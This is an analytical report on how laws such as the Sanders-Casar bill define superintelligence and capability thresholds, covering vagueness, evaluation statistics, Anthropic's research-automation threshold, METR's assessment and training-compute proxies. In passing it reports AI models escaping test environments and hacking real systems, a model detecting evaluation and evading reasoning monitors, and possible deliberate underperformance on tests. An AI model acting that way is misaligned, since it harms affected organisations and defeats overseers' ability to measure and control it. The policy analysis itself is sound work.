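The Sanders-Casar bill would also ban any system with sufficient capabilities to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, however it compares with people at other tasks. Applying this definition doesn't require counting the domains in which a system matches or exceeds people. It would cover a system that is mediocre at most things but can design and release a pandemic pathogen, but not one that is merely a superb translator. In Diver's terms, the definition is highly congruent with its purpose, because the sponsors fear disempowerment.

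The sponsors also changed the wording on disempowerment. On September 3 the examples included "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government", but by September 23 the press release mentioned only overthrowing it. The earlier wording might have covered software that nobody would call superintelligent, since a decent propaganda tool can arguably undermine a government. The later summary also added destruction to disempowerment, so it might also cover a system that could kill a great many people without taking control of anything.

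Britain's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, from the Labour MP Alex Sobel, defines superintelligence by a similar outcome, the power to render the authorities ineffective. The campaign group ControlAI drafted it with help from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* describes a text that would prohibit superintelligence, monitor and restrict its precursors, and have Britain start negotiating an international agreement. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, quotes a speech for the bill that describes superintelligence as "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres", able to seize critical infrastructure. But authorities can be ineffective to different degrees. A cyberattack that closes a council's offices for a week makes one authority temporarily ineffective, and people have carried out such attacks without superintelligence.

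The lawyer Katalina Hernandez has made the main argument against outcome definitions, that they cannot take effect before the harm. If a law bans "AI that could cause human extinction", a developer will deny that its system could, and the regulator may have no way to prove otherwise until it has happened. She compares this with nuclear controls, where inspectors can measure quantities of material long before any harm occurs. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, as roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb. She wants AI bans to use thresholds of this kind.

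On paper, the Sanders-Casar wording applies before any harm occurs, because it covers a system that has the capability, whether or not anyone has used it. Hernandez's objection is strong as a point about proof, because no laboratory can safely test whether a model could overthrow a government. The answer would also depend on what the model can connect to, how well other people defend their computers and how quickly somebody notices what it is doing. The same model might be able to do enormous damage with access to a power grid and none on a disconnected machine. An outcome definition therefore depends partly on a system's effective authority, which someone has to estimate before they can say whether the law applies.

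The nuclear comparison has limits too. The Non-Proliferation Treaty bans most countries from acquiring nuclear weapons without defining a weapon by weight. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses threshold quantities to plan inspections, and a government that secretly diverts seven kilograms of plutonium, just under the threshold, still breaks the rules. Nuclear law combines a broad prohibition with exact numbers for inspectors, and a ban on superintelligence could do the same. But the plutonium numbers are useful because physicists know roughly how much a bomb needs. No known quantity is as reliably connected to the power to disempower humanity, though several bills use training compute for lack of a better measure.

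Another reply to Hernandez is that a campaign can use a loose phrase and leave drafters to make it exact. In 1994 Congress banned "semiautomatic assault weapons", which was not a precise term either. The statute named some guns by make and model and defined others by their features. The ban covered a semiautomatic rifle with a detachable magazine if it also had at least two features from a short list that included a folding stock and a bayonet mount. That made the law much easier to apply, and manufacturers responded by removing features and selling very similar rifles. The example supports the reply on clarity, but it also suggests that a list of features can fail to capture the danger that led legislators to write it.

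### Precursors

The precursor part of the Sanders-Casar bill, which is S. 5493 in the Senate, is the closest it comes to such a list. Reason, a libertarian magazine, reports that the bill defines a precursor as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence and names six. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them, and deployment includes use inside the company. The listed traits include the ability to:

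- automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development
- get around restrictions to hack into computers
- give "uplift" to the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceive humans
- modify its own functions

The sponsors' first summary also named subverting shutdown commands among the dangerous capabilities that the new agency would have companies remove.

These traits are more specific than "human cognitive performance", but they vary a lot in how much they exclude. Almost any chatbot can deceive a person in some sense, because it can write a convincing lie on request. An agent that edits the file containing its own standing instructions has arguably modified its functions. For weapons, the amount of uplift depends on what help the person already had, such as from a search engine. A court would probably interpret all of these traits more narrowly, but the drafters could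 have specified how much deception or uplift is too much.

Reason's main objection is that the ban would cover current models as the sponsors themselves describe them. In their September 23 press release, the sponsors say that AI models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers. If both claims are true, the leading laboratories already have systems that the bill would make it a crime to possess.

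Whether the bill covers a system that does AI research depends on what "automate" means. Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) reports Anthropic's statement that its Claude model leads 26% of the company's model research and development. "Leads" means that Claude can complete most of a given task from a general instruction while people supervise. The article also notes that AI companies disagree about what counts as "recursive self-improvement", in which AI designs better AI. Some use the phrase for any feedback from AI into the next model, and others only for a fully autonomous process. A defence lawyer could argue that the bill covers only a system that automates the whole process, which Claude does not. But Reason notes that "automate" appears without any adverb, and a prosecutor would presumably argue that automating a quarter of the work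 is enough.

The alternative wording, "greatly accelerate", needs a measurement. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, adds that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, with substantial uncertainty. On a simple reading, Anthropic would have moved at about 1.2 times the old rate without that help, so AI made progress about two-thirds faster. People could disagree about whether that counts as "greatly".

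Even the two-thirds figure would be hard to defend in court. Salvaggio notes that Anthropic commissioned the assessment and redacted the evidence that METR had found most useful. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, by a writer who works at OpenAI, relays the criticism that Anthropic's spending on computing power has grown even faster than its models' capabilities. If so, the extra computers may explain more of the progress than AI assistance does. A jury would have to separate the two causes using data that the company considers secret. Anthropic made the prosecutor's job slightly easier when it told investors, in a filing for its stock market launch, that it might "imminently" meet its safety policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI.

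Reason's objection is stronger for hacking, because AI models have already done it. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* lists the incidents that Sanders's office cited. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's models first broke out of an isolated test environment. In three other cases, Claude models reached the internet from third-party test environments and got into real organisations' systems without authorisation. A Meta model hacked another company after a configuration mistake gave it internet access. These companies would find it difficult to argue that their models lacked the ability to hack.

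A ban that covers existing products is not necessarily badly drafted, however. Casar said that the bill would "immediately halt" dangerous capabilities such as AI, instead of humans, developing new AI, so he may well want it to cover what laboratories are doing now. A legislature can ban a product already on sale, as many have done with asbestos, and can do so in clear words, so how much a ban covers is a separate question from whether people can tell what it covers. Reason shows that the ban is broader than its title, which voters and members of Congress ought to know.

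In November, Casar told an interviewer that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement would be an important priority in the new Congress. When asked how it would work, he referred to the larger bill. *Iron Makes Iron* suggests one way to write a narrower bill. The article distinguishes "weak recursion", in which AI is an important input into making better AI, from handing control of AI development to AI with little real human oversight. It describes weak recursion as long-standing practice and supports laws against the loss of human control.

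A permission rule could partly address this narrower concern. A law could forbid any agent to start a large training run, or to change the code that trains a model, without a named person's approval. The company could check its own settings to see whether it complied, without deciding what "greatly accelerate" means. But it would still comply if a tired supervisor approved everything and AI did nearly all the research.

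### Vagueness and a 20-year sentence

The penalties make it much more important to define the terms well. Tom's Guide reports that company decision-makers and some other individuals who "recklessly" violate the law could get up to 20 years in prison. Companies could lose their authorisation to operate and forfeit assets. In their summaries, the sponsors use the term "corporate death penalty" and compare the prison terms with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

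In the United States, the constitutional guarantee of due process lets courts strike down a criminal law for being too vague. A law is too vague if it fails to give ordinary people fair notice of the conduct it punishes, or if it is so loose that it invites arbitrary enforcement.

In Johnson v. United States (2015), the Supreme Court applied this test to a law on illegal gun possession. The law raised the sentence from a maximum of ten years to a minimum of fifteen for people with three earlier convictions for serious drug offences or violent felonies. Violent felonies included any crime involving "conduct that presents a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". To apply these words, judges had to imagine the ordinary version of a crime, estimate its risk, and decide whether that risk was high enough. The Court held that the clause was void because of the combined uncertainty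 about how to estimate the risk and how much risk was enough.

Before approving a training run under the Sanders-Casar bill, a research manager would similarly have to predict what the finished model could do and guess which people and domains a jury would compare it with. The phrase "could lead to" superintelligence may be worse if the six traits are only examples, because a prosecutor could add a seventh by imagining how some other ability might develop in future systems, much like imagining the ordinary version of a crime. The phrase does little harm if the list is complete.

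The bill has a reasonable defence. In Johnson, the Court said it did not doubt the constitutionality of laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to what a defendant actually did. Expert witnesses can test an actual trained model, so nobody has to imagine an ordinary version of it. American criminal statutes have also long included vague terms. In Nash v. United States (1913), the Court upheld criminal penalties for "undue" restraints on trade. Justice Holmes wrote that the law is full of cases where "a man's fate depends on his estimating rightly" some matter of degree.

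Reason objects that the bill would punish reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In American criminal law, recklessness usually means that a person knew of a substantial risk and ignored it. Legislatures punish reckless killing, so it is reasonable to punish recklessness about a danger to everyone. Requiring recklessness also gives some protection to engineers, who would not be guilty if they had no reason to suspect anything. But the requirement works properly only if people can tell what they must not risk. An executive who ignores internal tests showing that a model can break into computers knows what the risk is, but whether a model "exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains" may be a matter of philosophical dispute.

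A court would therefore probably be more willing to uphold a conviction based on the hacking trait than on the comparison with people. The new department could reduce the problem by publishing tests, though somebody would still have to choose what to test. Congress could limit prison to cases where a company carried on after a written warning, or rely on civil penalties, for which courts usually tolerate more vagueness. All of these changes would move the bill from a standard towards a rule, in Kaplow's sense.

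### The sponsors' case

Sanders and Casar have better reasons for a broad ban than their critics sometimes acknowledge. They say that companies have admitted they may be losing control of their systems, and the break-ins of 2026 support their case. According to MeriTalk, Sanders's office also pointed out that major AI companies had said they would pause if their technology became too hard to operate safely, and said that none had taken meaningful steps to back this up. Casar told reporters that letting companies make voluntary commitments based on their own tolerance for risk is "not how this works in any other industry".

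Some employees at AI companies agree. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, supported the bill because he thought superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, said that an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path. Their views make it harder to dismiss the bill as the work of politicians who don't understand the technology, though they don't establish that the danger is real.

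If the sponsors are right about the danger, it makes sense to accept a poor definition. A ban that wrongly covers some harmless systems costs money and delays useful products, but Congress can repeal it, whereas nobody might be in a position to amend a ban that narrowly missed a system able to disempower humanity. An unclear boundary could even be useful, because careful companies will keep some distance from it, while they can build systems that fall just short of a precise one. This argument justifies a pause or a licensing scheme much better than it justifies a long prison sentence, since fairness to a defendant doesn't depend on how bad the worst case is.

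The bill also includes limits that don't depend on how "superintelligence" is defined. Stan reports that the pause would start at once, would apply to systems above a set amount of training compute, and would end when the department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, companies would need a charter to build or sell advanced AI. Roll Call adds that they would have to submit plans before development and get approval before public deployment. So a company could not keep building while lawyers argued about whether its model was smarter than people. This partly answers Tsipursky's complaint that disputes over definitions let companies keep deploying, but the answer relies on training compute as a proxy for capability and very little on the definition of superintelligence.

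### "Super Intelligence" as an official name

The day before Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that he would encourage superintelligence rather than restrain it. He also announced that US documents would replace the word "artificial" with "super", because "artificial" makes the intelligence "sound fake", Common Dreams reported. An executive order on September 29 then directed federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence" but left the legal definition unchanged, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026).

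An agency that follows the order would call an ordinary spam filter Super Intelligence. If Congress also passed the Sanders-Casar bill, one department could be buying software it calls Super Intelligence while another supervised the destruction of artificial superintelligence. This would confuse the public more than the courts, because a judge would apply the bill's definition. The spam filter would stay legal whatever the agency called it, and a company could not avoid the ban by calling a dangerous model something else.

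## Finding out whether a model has crossed a capability threshold

Suppose Congress settles on a definition and places heavy duties on any model that does at least as well as professional programmers on a set of 200 programming tasks. To decide whether the statute covers a new model, a regulator needs a score for the model and a score for the programmers, and either could be wrong.

### Getting a model to show its ability

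A model's score depends partly on how much effort testers put into elicitation, which means bringing out the model's full ability. They can have the model write out its reasoning before it answers, or let it try a task several times and keep the best attempt, a technique called best-of-N. If a model solves a task on 30% of attempts, best-of-N with five attempts will solve it about 83% of the time, provided the testers can recognise a correct solution. So a finding that a model "can't" do something means little without the number of attempts.

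Companies that take testing seriously still get this wrong. In the published history of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary safety policy, Anthropic (2026) concedes that some of its tests in 2024 lacked basic techniques such as these, though it thought it was unlikely to have substantially underrated its models. One round of tests also finished three days late, which gave staff time to improve the elicitation. The company then lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six to avoid rushed work. A regulator with a statutory deadline would face a similar trade-off between testing often and testing thoroughly.

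Companies currently have a commercial reason to elicit a model's full capabilities, because high scores sell products, but a legal threshold would give them a reason to test less thoroughly. A company could test the model with ordinary tools and stop early, without falsifying anything.

### A score close to the threshold

Suppose the programmers average 72% on the 200 tasks and the model solves 140 of them, or 70%. If the tasks are a fair sample of the work the law is concerned with, the standard error of the model's score is the square root of 0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 200, or about 3.2 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, from about 64% to 76%. The programmers' 72% is well inside that range, so the test doesn't show whether the model is better or worse than they are. To distinguish a two-point gap from chance, the regulator would need about 2,000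 tasks, and someone would have to write them, check them and try them out on people.

Then an engineer gives the model a better tool for running its own code, and it scores 78% without any retraining. The new interval, from just over 72% to about 84%, is above the threshold only if the 72% is treated as exact. If the 72% came from one human attempt at each of 200 tasks, it has its own standard error, and the interval for the model's six-point lead runs from about −2.5 to +14.5 points. Comparing the two task by task might narrow that interval, if people and the model tend to fail on the same tasks. The software around a model can also change its score by much more than eight points, as it did for GPT-6 Astra on ARC Prize's games.

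A statute can specify how to treat uncertainty. It could cover a model unless the whole interval lies below the human score, which would cover this model even at 70%. Or it could exempt a model unless the whole interval lies above the human score, but then the company would want a short test, because fewer tasks give a wider interval. On 50 tasks, a score of 78% has an interval from about 67% to 89%, so the model would be exempt. The statute could also use the score alone, but then a model exactly as good as the programmers would be covered or exempt more or less at random.

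### The people in the comparison

Good human baselines are expensive, so evaluators tend to use few people. Hall and Myers (2026) compared AI models with the published work of one leading political scientist in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* They found that the newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. A company facing legal duties would ask why the law should measure its model against that person.

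Experts also disagree about what a good answer is. Anthropic has built a test from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, each labeled with the proposal that experienced researchers preferred. Anthropic estimates that human researchers agree with the labels 77% of the time. A model that scored 80% would beat that baseline, but this would only show that it predicts researchers' preferences better than human researchers do.

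### Leaked questions and recognised tests

A model may do well on a test because its training data included the questions. SWE-bench Verified was for some time a leading test of whether AI could fix faults in real software. In February 2026, OpenAI said the test had lost its value, as Epoch AI recounts in *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). Some of the problems had appeared in models' training data, which inflates scores, and many of the checks that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions, which lowers scores. The two errors may not cancel out. If a statute had named SWE-bench Verified as its test, Congress would have had to amend it.

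Evaluators can keep the questions secret, but then a company can't run the test itself to find out whether the law covers its model. In Diver's terms, the rule becomes less accessible.

Adding more questions doesn't help if a model behaves differently when it detects a test. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which describes the model's testing, reports more signs than before that the model detected that it was being evaluated. AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026). In some tests, the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. This is not evidence that it scored low on purpose. But if a model did score low on purpose, the regulator would see only the low score, and an investigator looking for the cause would turn early on to the model's written reasoning.

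### Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research

Anthropic has spent years applying a capability threshold to its own models, with far better access to them than any regulator has. The threshold covers AI that automates AI research, which is roughly the first precursor trait in the Sanders-Casar bill. Anthropic has rewritten the threshold several times.

In March 2025 Anthropic divided its capability threshold for AI research into two levels. A model would reach the lower level if it could fully automate entry-level AI research, and the higher if it could cause a "dramatic acceleration" in the rate at which AI scales. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower level, but wrote that ruling this out took "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". It had already promised a report on the risk of sabotage for every new frontier model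 clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. A law could similarly impose a duty without settling whether a model has crossed a threshold, if the duty is light enough to apply in doubtful cases.

Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the whole policy. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* says the old version had a binary trigger, under which the company would stop training at a set threshold unless it could be certain of safety. The new version allowed more flexible responses. It also described the research threshold as AI that would "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean twice as much progress in model capabilities or twice as much output per researcher. These can be very different, because researchers who write code twice as fast may still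 have to wait for the same computers to finish their experiments. In April Anthropic specified that it meant progress in capabilities.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) sets out the current wording of Anthropic's threshold. A single model can meet it if the model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. Anthropic can also meet it by observing or expecting two years' worth of overall progress in one year. That pace must be double both the fastest sustained progress Anthropic has seen without significant help from AI and the progress it would now expect without such help. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

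This is much more exact than "greatly accelerate", the phrase in the Sanders-Casar bill. But it requires estimating how fast Anthropic would be moving today if its researchers barely used AI, which nobody can observe.

The company's judgements under the policy have been hard to defend. Anthropic argued in its February report that catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low, but METR (2026) reviewed the report in May 2026 and found that it did not adequately support that conclusion. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just under 2 and said the true figure was plausibly above it. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

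METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

### METR's assessment of November 5

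The review of the August report was part of a much larger assessment, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR did the assessment. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on it from August 12 to October 29, holding about fifteen interviews and examining internal data on benchmark results, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR's main public measurement compares growth before and after October 2025 in Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score.

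| Estimate | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Growth of the index since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, under alternative choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The same, with models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Anthropic's earlier figure, from its Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

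The threshold is a factor of 2, so the ranges in the table don't settle whether it has been crossed. The figures of 1.7 and 1.9 differ because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Nobody outside the company could have made that correction. METR says the 1.4 figure may be lower because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

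Anthropic's definition also requires AI to be responsible for a substantial part of the speed-up. METR's guess of about 80% would meet that condition, though METR thinks other factors probably contributed to the faster progress of late 2025. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. This partly answers the criticism that bigger computers explain Anthropic's progress, but it doesn't by itself rule out the computing power that researchers use for experiments as a cause.

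Staff surveys gave a much larger number. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls, employees using Anthropic's best internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and one person's productivity gain is not the same as the company's. If Anthropic had kept defining the threshold by researchers' productivity, a prosecutor could have used these answers to argue that the company had reached six times the threshold.

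METR's figures could be too high if models are improving faster on tasks a computer can grade than on messier work, or if Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. They could be too low if some growth rates have risen again recently. The benchmarks are also close to saturation, which makes further progress harder to measure.

Experts did not all interpret the same two documents the same way. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but describes the investigation as her colleagues' work, concluded from their report and Anthropic's policy that the company seemed to have crossed the threshold. On November 9, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic wrote that this model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner reports that the next day Anthropic told investors it had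 determined that it had met the threshold, explaining that it was relying on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. The two statements are compatible, since one is about a single model and the other about the company's pace, but they show how much the policy depends on the word "expect".

### How fast the measured quantity moves

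Some of the abilities behind this acceleration may be changing in less time than a regulator would need to hold a hearing. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measures skill at designing experiments and drawing conclusions from them, using eight open-ended problems typical of leading AI research. The model under test decides which experiments to run, and a separate coding agent carries them out. Every model is paired with the same agent, so the result doesn't depend on how well the model writes code. A run stops after 40 hours of computing on a high-end AI chip or 120 hours of elapsed time.

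The score is a ratio of computing power. A model that matches the best human expert's result with half as much computing power for experiments scores 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the human cost per run. Twenty-four experts took part, with at least two on each problem, and the best attempt was the baseline. Recruiting more experts could have raised that baseline but not lowered it, so a company wanting to stay below "human-level" would have a reason to pay for more of them.

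The leading models' scores on this measure have doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. If a law gave a panel ninety days to reach a finding, models half as efficient as the experts at the start could match them by the time the panel reported.

But Sherburn also measured the quality of the final results, and that trend didn't change. Its doubling time was 14.6 months, a rise of only about 15% in ninety days. One likely reason for the difference is that small improvements near the top of a scale can take a lot of extra computing, so a slightly better model saves a lot of it. Both trends come from the same set of problems, so a regulator who wanted to act quickly could cite the three-month figure, and a company that wanted more time could cite the 14.6-month one.

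Models do worse when they have to choose a problem than when they are given one, as they are in TasteVal. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had six models write more than 90,000 research proposals from papers available in 2025, then compared the proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched human researchers on broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. So a law that referred to "human-level research judgement" could cover Opus 5.5 or exempt it, depending on which of these tests the regulator used.

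### Who holds the evidence

Anthropic gave METR what METR calls unprecedented access, and in return could remove any non-public information from the published report. Anthropic removed evidence that included forecasts for future models. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster.

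This is a good reason not to publish the evidence, but a poor reason to keep it from a regulator. A government inspector with a duty of confidence could read the forecasts without giving anyone a roadmap, and courts often handle trade secrets in closed session. METR also warns that it might lose future access if it criticises a company's redactions, and a legal right of access would help with that problem. Bot Mutiny adds that METR had not yet reached a conclusion when Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. A company could not drop such a check if the inspector had a right to the data.

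On METR's reading, the threshold may already have been crossed by July 15, almost four months before Anthropic's announcement to investors. The company kept releasing models during that time, including Mythos 5.2 the day before the announcement. This fits Tsipursky's second premise, that deployment continues during disputes, though the policy is partly responsible. Under the current version, crossing the threshold leads to closer monitoring of AI development, more security research and further assessments of whether models behave as intended, but it doesn't automatically halt releases. A statute could require stronger measures, or apply them from the day a credible evaluator raised a doubt.

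### Testing before the model exists

A regulator can test a model only after someone has built it. Reason points out that the Sanders-Casar bill forbids developing or possessing a system with a precursor trait. A test that revealed the trait could therefore also show that the company had already broken the law.

A company can test partly trained versions of a model and leave a safety margin. Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold margin in scale, so that the company would have warning well before a model became dangerous. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that it could not confidently predict that margin with its methods, and said it had relied on observation and rough predictions instead.

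Another way to act in time is to base the threshold on what a company expects. Anthropic had told investors that it had previously failed to notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, so it had good reason to look ahead. But it didn't specify in its announcement which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. A company can be frank about its expectations in a voluntary policy with little risk. If the same words triggered legal duties, its lawyers would probably advise more modest forecasts, and a prosecutor would have to prove what the company expected.

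### Narrow tests for named dangers

Defenders of capability thresholds can reply that most of these difficulties come from measuring something as broad as "human-level" or "the pace of research". A law could instead name a specific danger and define the test in advance. For example, it could require every new model to try to break into a sealed copy of a company network, with specified tools, a specified computing budget and 50 attempts. This test would need no human baseline, and it would matter much less whether the model had seen similar networks in training, because a model that learned the method there could still use it to break into a real network.

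This reply is strong when the model succeeds, because one break-in under the agreed conditions proves that the model can do it, however intelligence is defined. Failure is much weaker evidence, because a model that fails all 50 times could still have a true success rate of nearly 6% per attempt. At that rate, someone who made 50 attempts of their own would get in about 95% of the time. They might also use better tools than the regulator did.

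Fixed tests go out of date as well. In 2024, about a year after adopting its policy, Anthropic replaced the autonomy tasks in it with ones it thought gave stronger evidence. In May 2026 it revised its threshold for chemical and biological weapons to match the threat more closely. A legislature would therefore have to let an agency update the tests, and companies would lobby the agency about every change.

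Even so, narrow tests address much of Tsipursky's complaint about benchmarks. They replace a dispute about what intelligence is with one about tools, budgets and numbers of attempts, which engineers can often settle. The law would still have to specify what happens when a model doesn't show the capability in a test, since the model may be safe or the testers may not have tried hard enough. It could require the company to show that the elicitation was thorough, but that would add cost and delay for harmless models too.

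## Training compute and other numbers used in place of capability

A regulator can avoid most of these testing problems by measuring something simpler than ability. The usual choice is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A regulator could also use how well a model predicts text or how much money its developer spends. An informed person can look up all three, much as they could look up a permission, so a rule can avoid measuring ability without being based on permissions.

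### Counting the operations

To train a model, a developer feeds it text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and adjusts its parameters (the numbers that make up the network) so that it predicts the text better. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make the prediction, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. This gives the usual estimate:

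training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens would need 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations to train. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (Osogami, 2025) gives about the same figure for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a real model of nearly this size. Both figures are above the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 and below 10^26, the figure in California's SB 53 and in S. 2938, the Hawley-Blumenthal bill. To reach 10^26, the developer would have to train the same 400-billion-parameter model on about 42 trillion tokens.

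The formula should count only the parameters a model uses for each token, which in many recent models are a fraction of the total. It also covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for results such as code that passes its tests. In 2025 Ball and Ramakrishnan reported estimates that the stages after pretraining took 10 to 20% of a model's training compute, and many observers expected that share to grow.

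They also list questions that a statute would have to answer. Training runs often fail and restart from an earlier point, so the law has to specify whether the repeated work counts twice. If a model goes on learning after its release, all the computing that runs it might count as training. And if a covered model produces a more efficient design, the law has to specify whether it also covers a model that uses that design and needs less compute to train. Each question has several reasonable answers, and two states could choose different ones.

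### What the laws attach to the number

| | EU AI Act | SB 53 (California) | S. 2938 (US Senate bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Main duties | notify the Commission; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; secure the model | publish a report with each new frontier model; report critical safety incidents; if yearly revenue exceeds $500 million, also publish and follow a safety framework | join a federal testing programme before deployment |
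| Can the developer rebut it? | yes, in exceptional cases | no | no |
| Who can change the figure? | the Commission, by delegated act | the legislature, after yearly advice from a state agency | Congress would have to approve |

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high-impact capabilities", but the developer can argue that the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. Compute therefore determines which developers must notify the Commission, and evidence about the model can change whether it is classified as posing systemic risk. If that evidence is unclear for a model above the threshold, the duties still apply, so developers have much less to gain from testing a model badly.

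The Californian version is closer to a pure rule. This makes it easier to apply, but a developer can't get an exemption for a large, harmless model, and a state official can't extend the rule to a small, dangerous one.

### Why the number drifts away from capability

Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that no research shows that models trained with more than 10^26 operations are especially dangerous. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, used the figure as a rough proxy, and its supporters mostly wanted to cover the generation of models after GPT-4.

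SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations may now exclude many of the most advanced models. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer operations than that, including models that advanced the state of the art. According to a LessWrong user, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning, so it isn't low just because the company left out the later stages of training. SB 53's definition of a frontier model would not cover these models. Anthropic would still be a "frontier developer" if it had trained one model above the threshold, and a commenter in the same discussion suspects that Fable and Mythos were above it. But the company would not owe California release reports for the models below it.

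According to a note that Willison (2025) quoted in March 2025, Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations but that it expected future models to be much bigger.

Training has become more efficient, so a developer can reach the same ability with fewer operations. The commenter on backslashN's post guesses that training methods new in 2026 improve a model about as much as tripling the computing would. If the operations needed to train a given ability fell threefold every year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 in a little over two years, or in one year if they fell tenfold every year.

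Developers can also get more ability out of a finished model by letting it compute for longer before it answers, as OpenAI did with o1, released in September 2024. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that o1-mini, a much smaller version, outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, although SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered it. A company could also run dozens of small models in parallel on parts of one task, and a threshold applied to each model separately would not cover any of them.

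A law could limit this running-time compute instead, but Osogami doubts that would work. Several people may run copies of the same agent without knowing of each other, and an agent can store the results of one run and use them in the next, so it isn't clear what counts as a single run. He proposes counting how many actions an agent takes in a row without a human. If experience shows that sequences of up to 99 actions carry very low risk, the law could allow 100, and so on. Actions are easier to count, though a developer could pack fifty commands into one script and call it one action. A long series of small extensions that each look safe could also lead to a dangerous limit.

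In distillation, a developer trains a small model on text generated by a large one. Suppose a 400-billion-parameter model generates a trillion tokens. At about two operations per parameter per token, this takes 8 × 10^23 operations. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on that text takes about 5 × 10^22 more. Under the EU AI Act's recitals, generating synthetic data counts as part of training, but the total is still less than a tenth of the EU threshold. The small model won't match the large one, but it may learn many of the capabilities that worry regulators.

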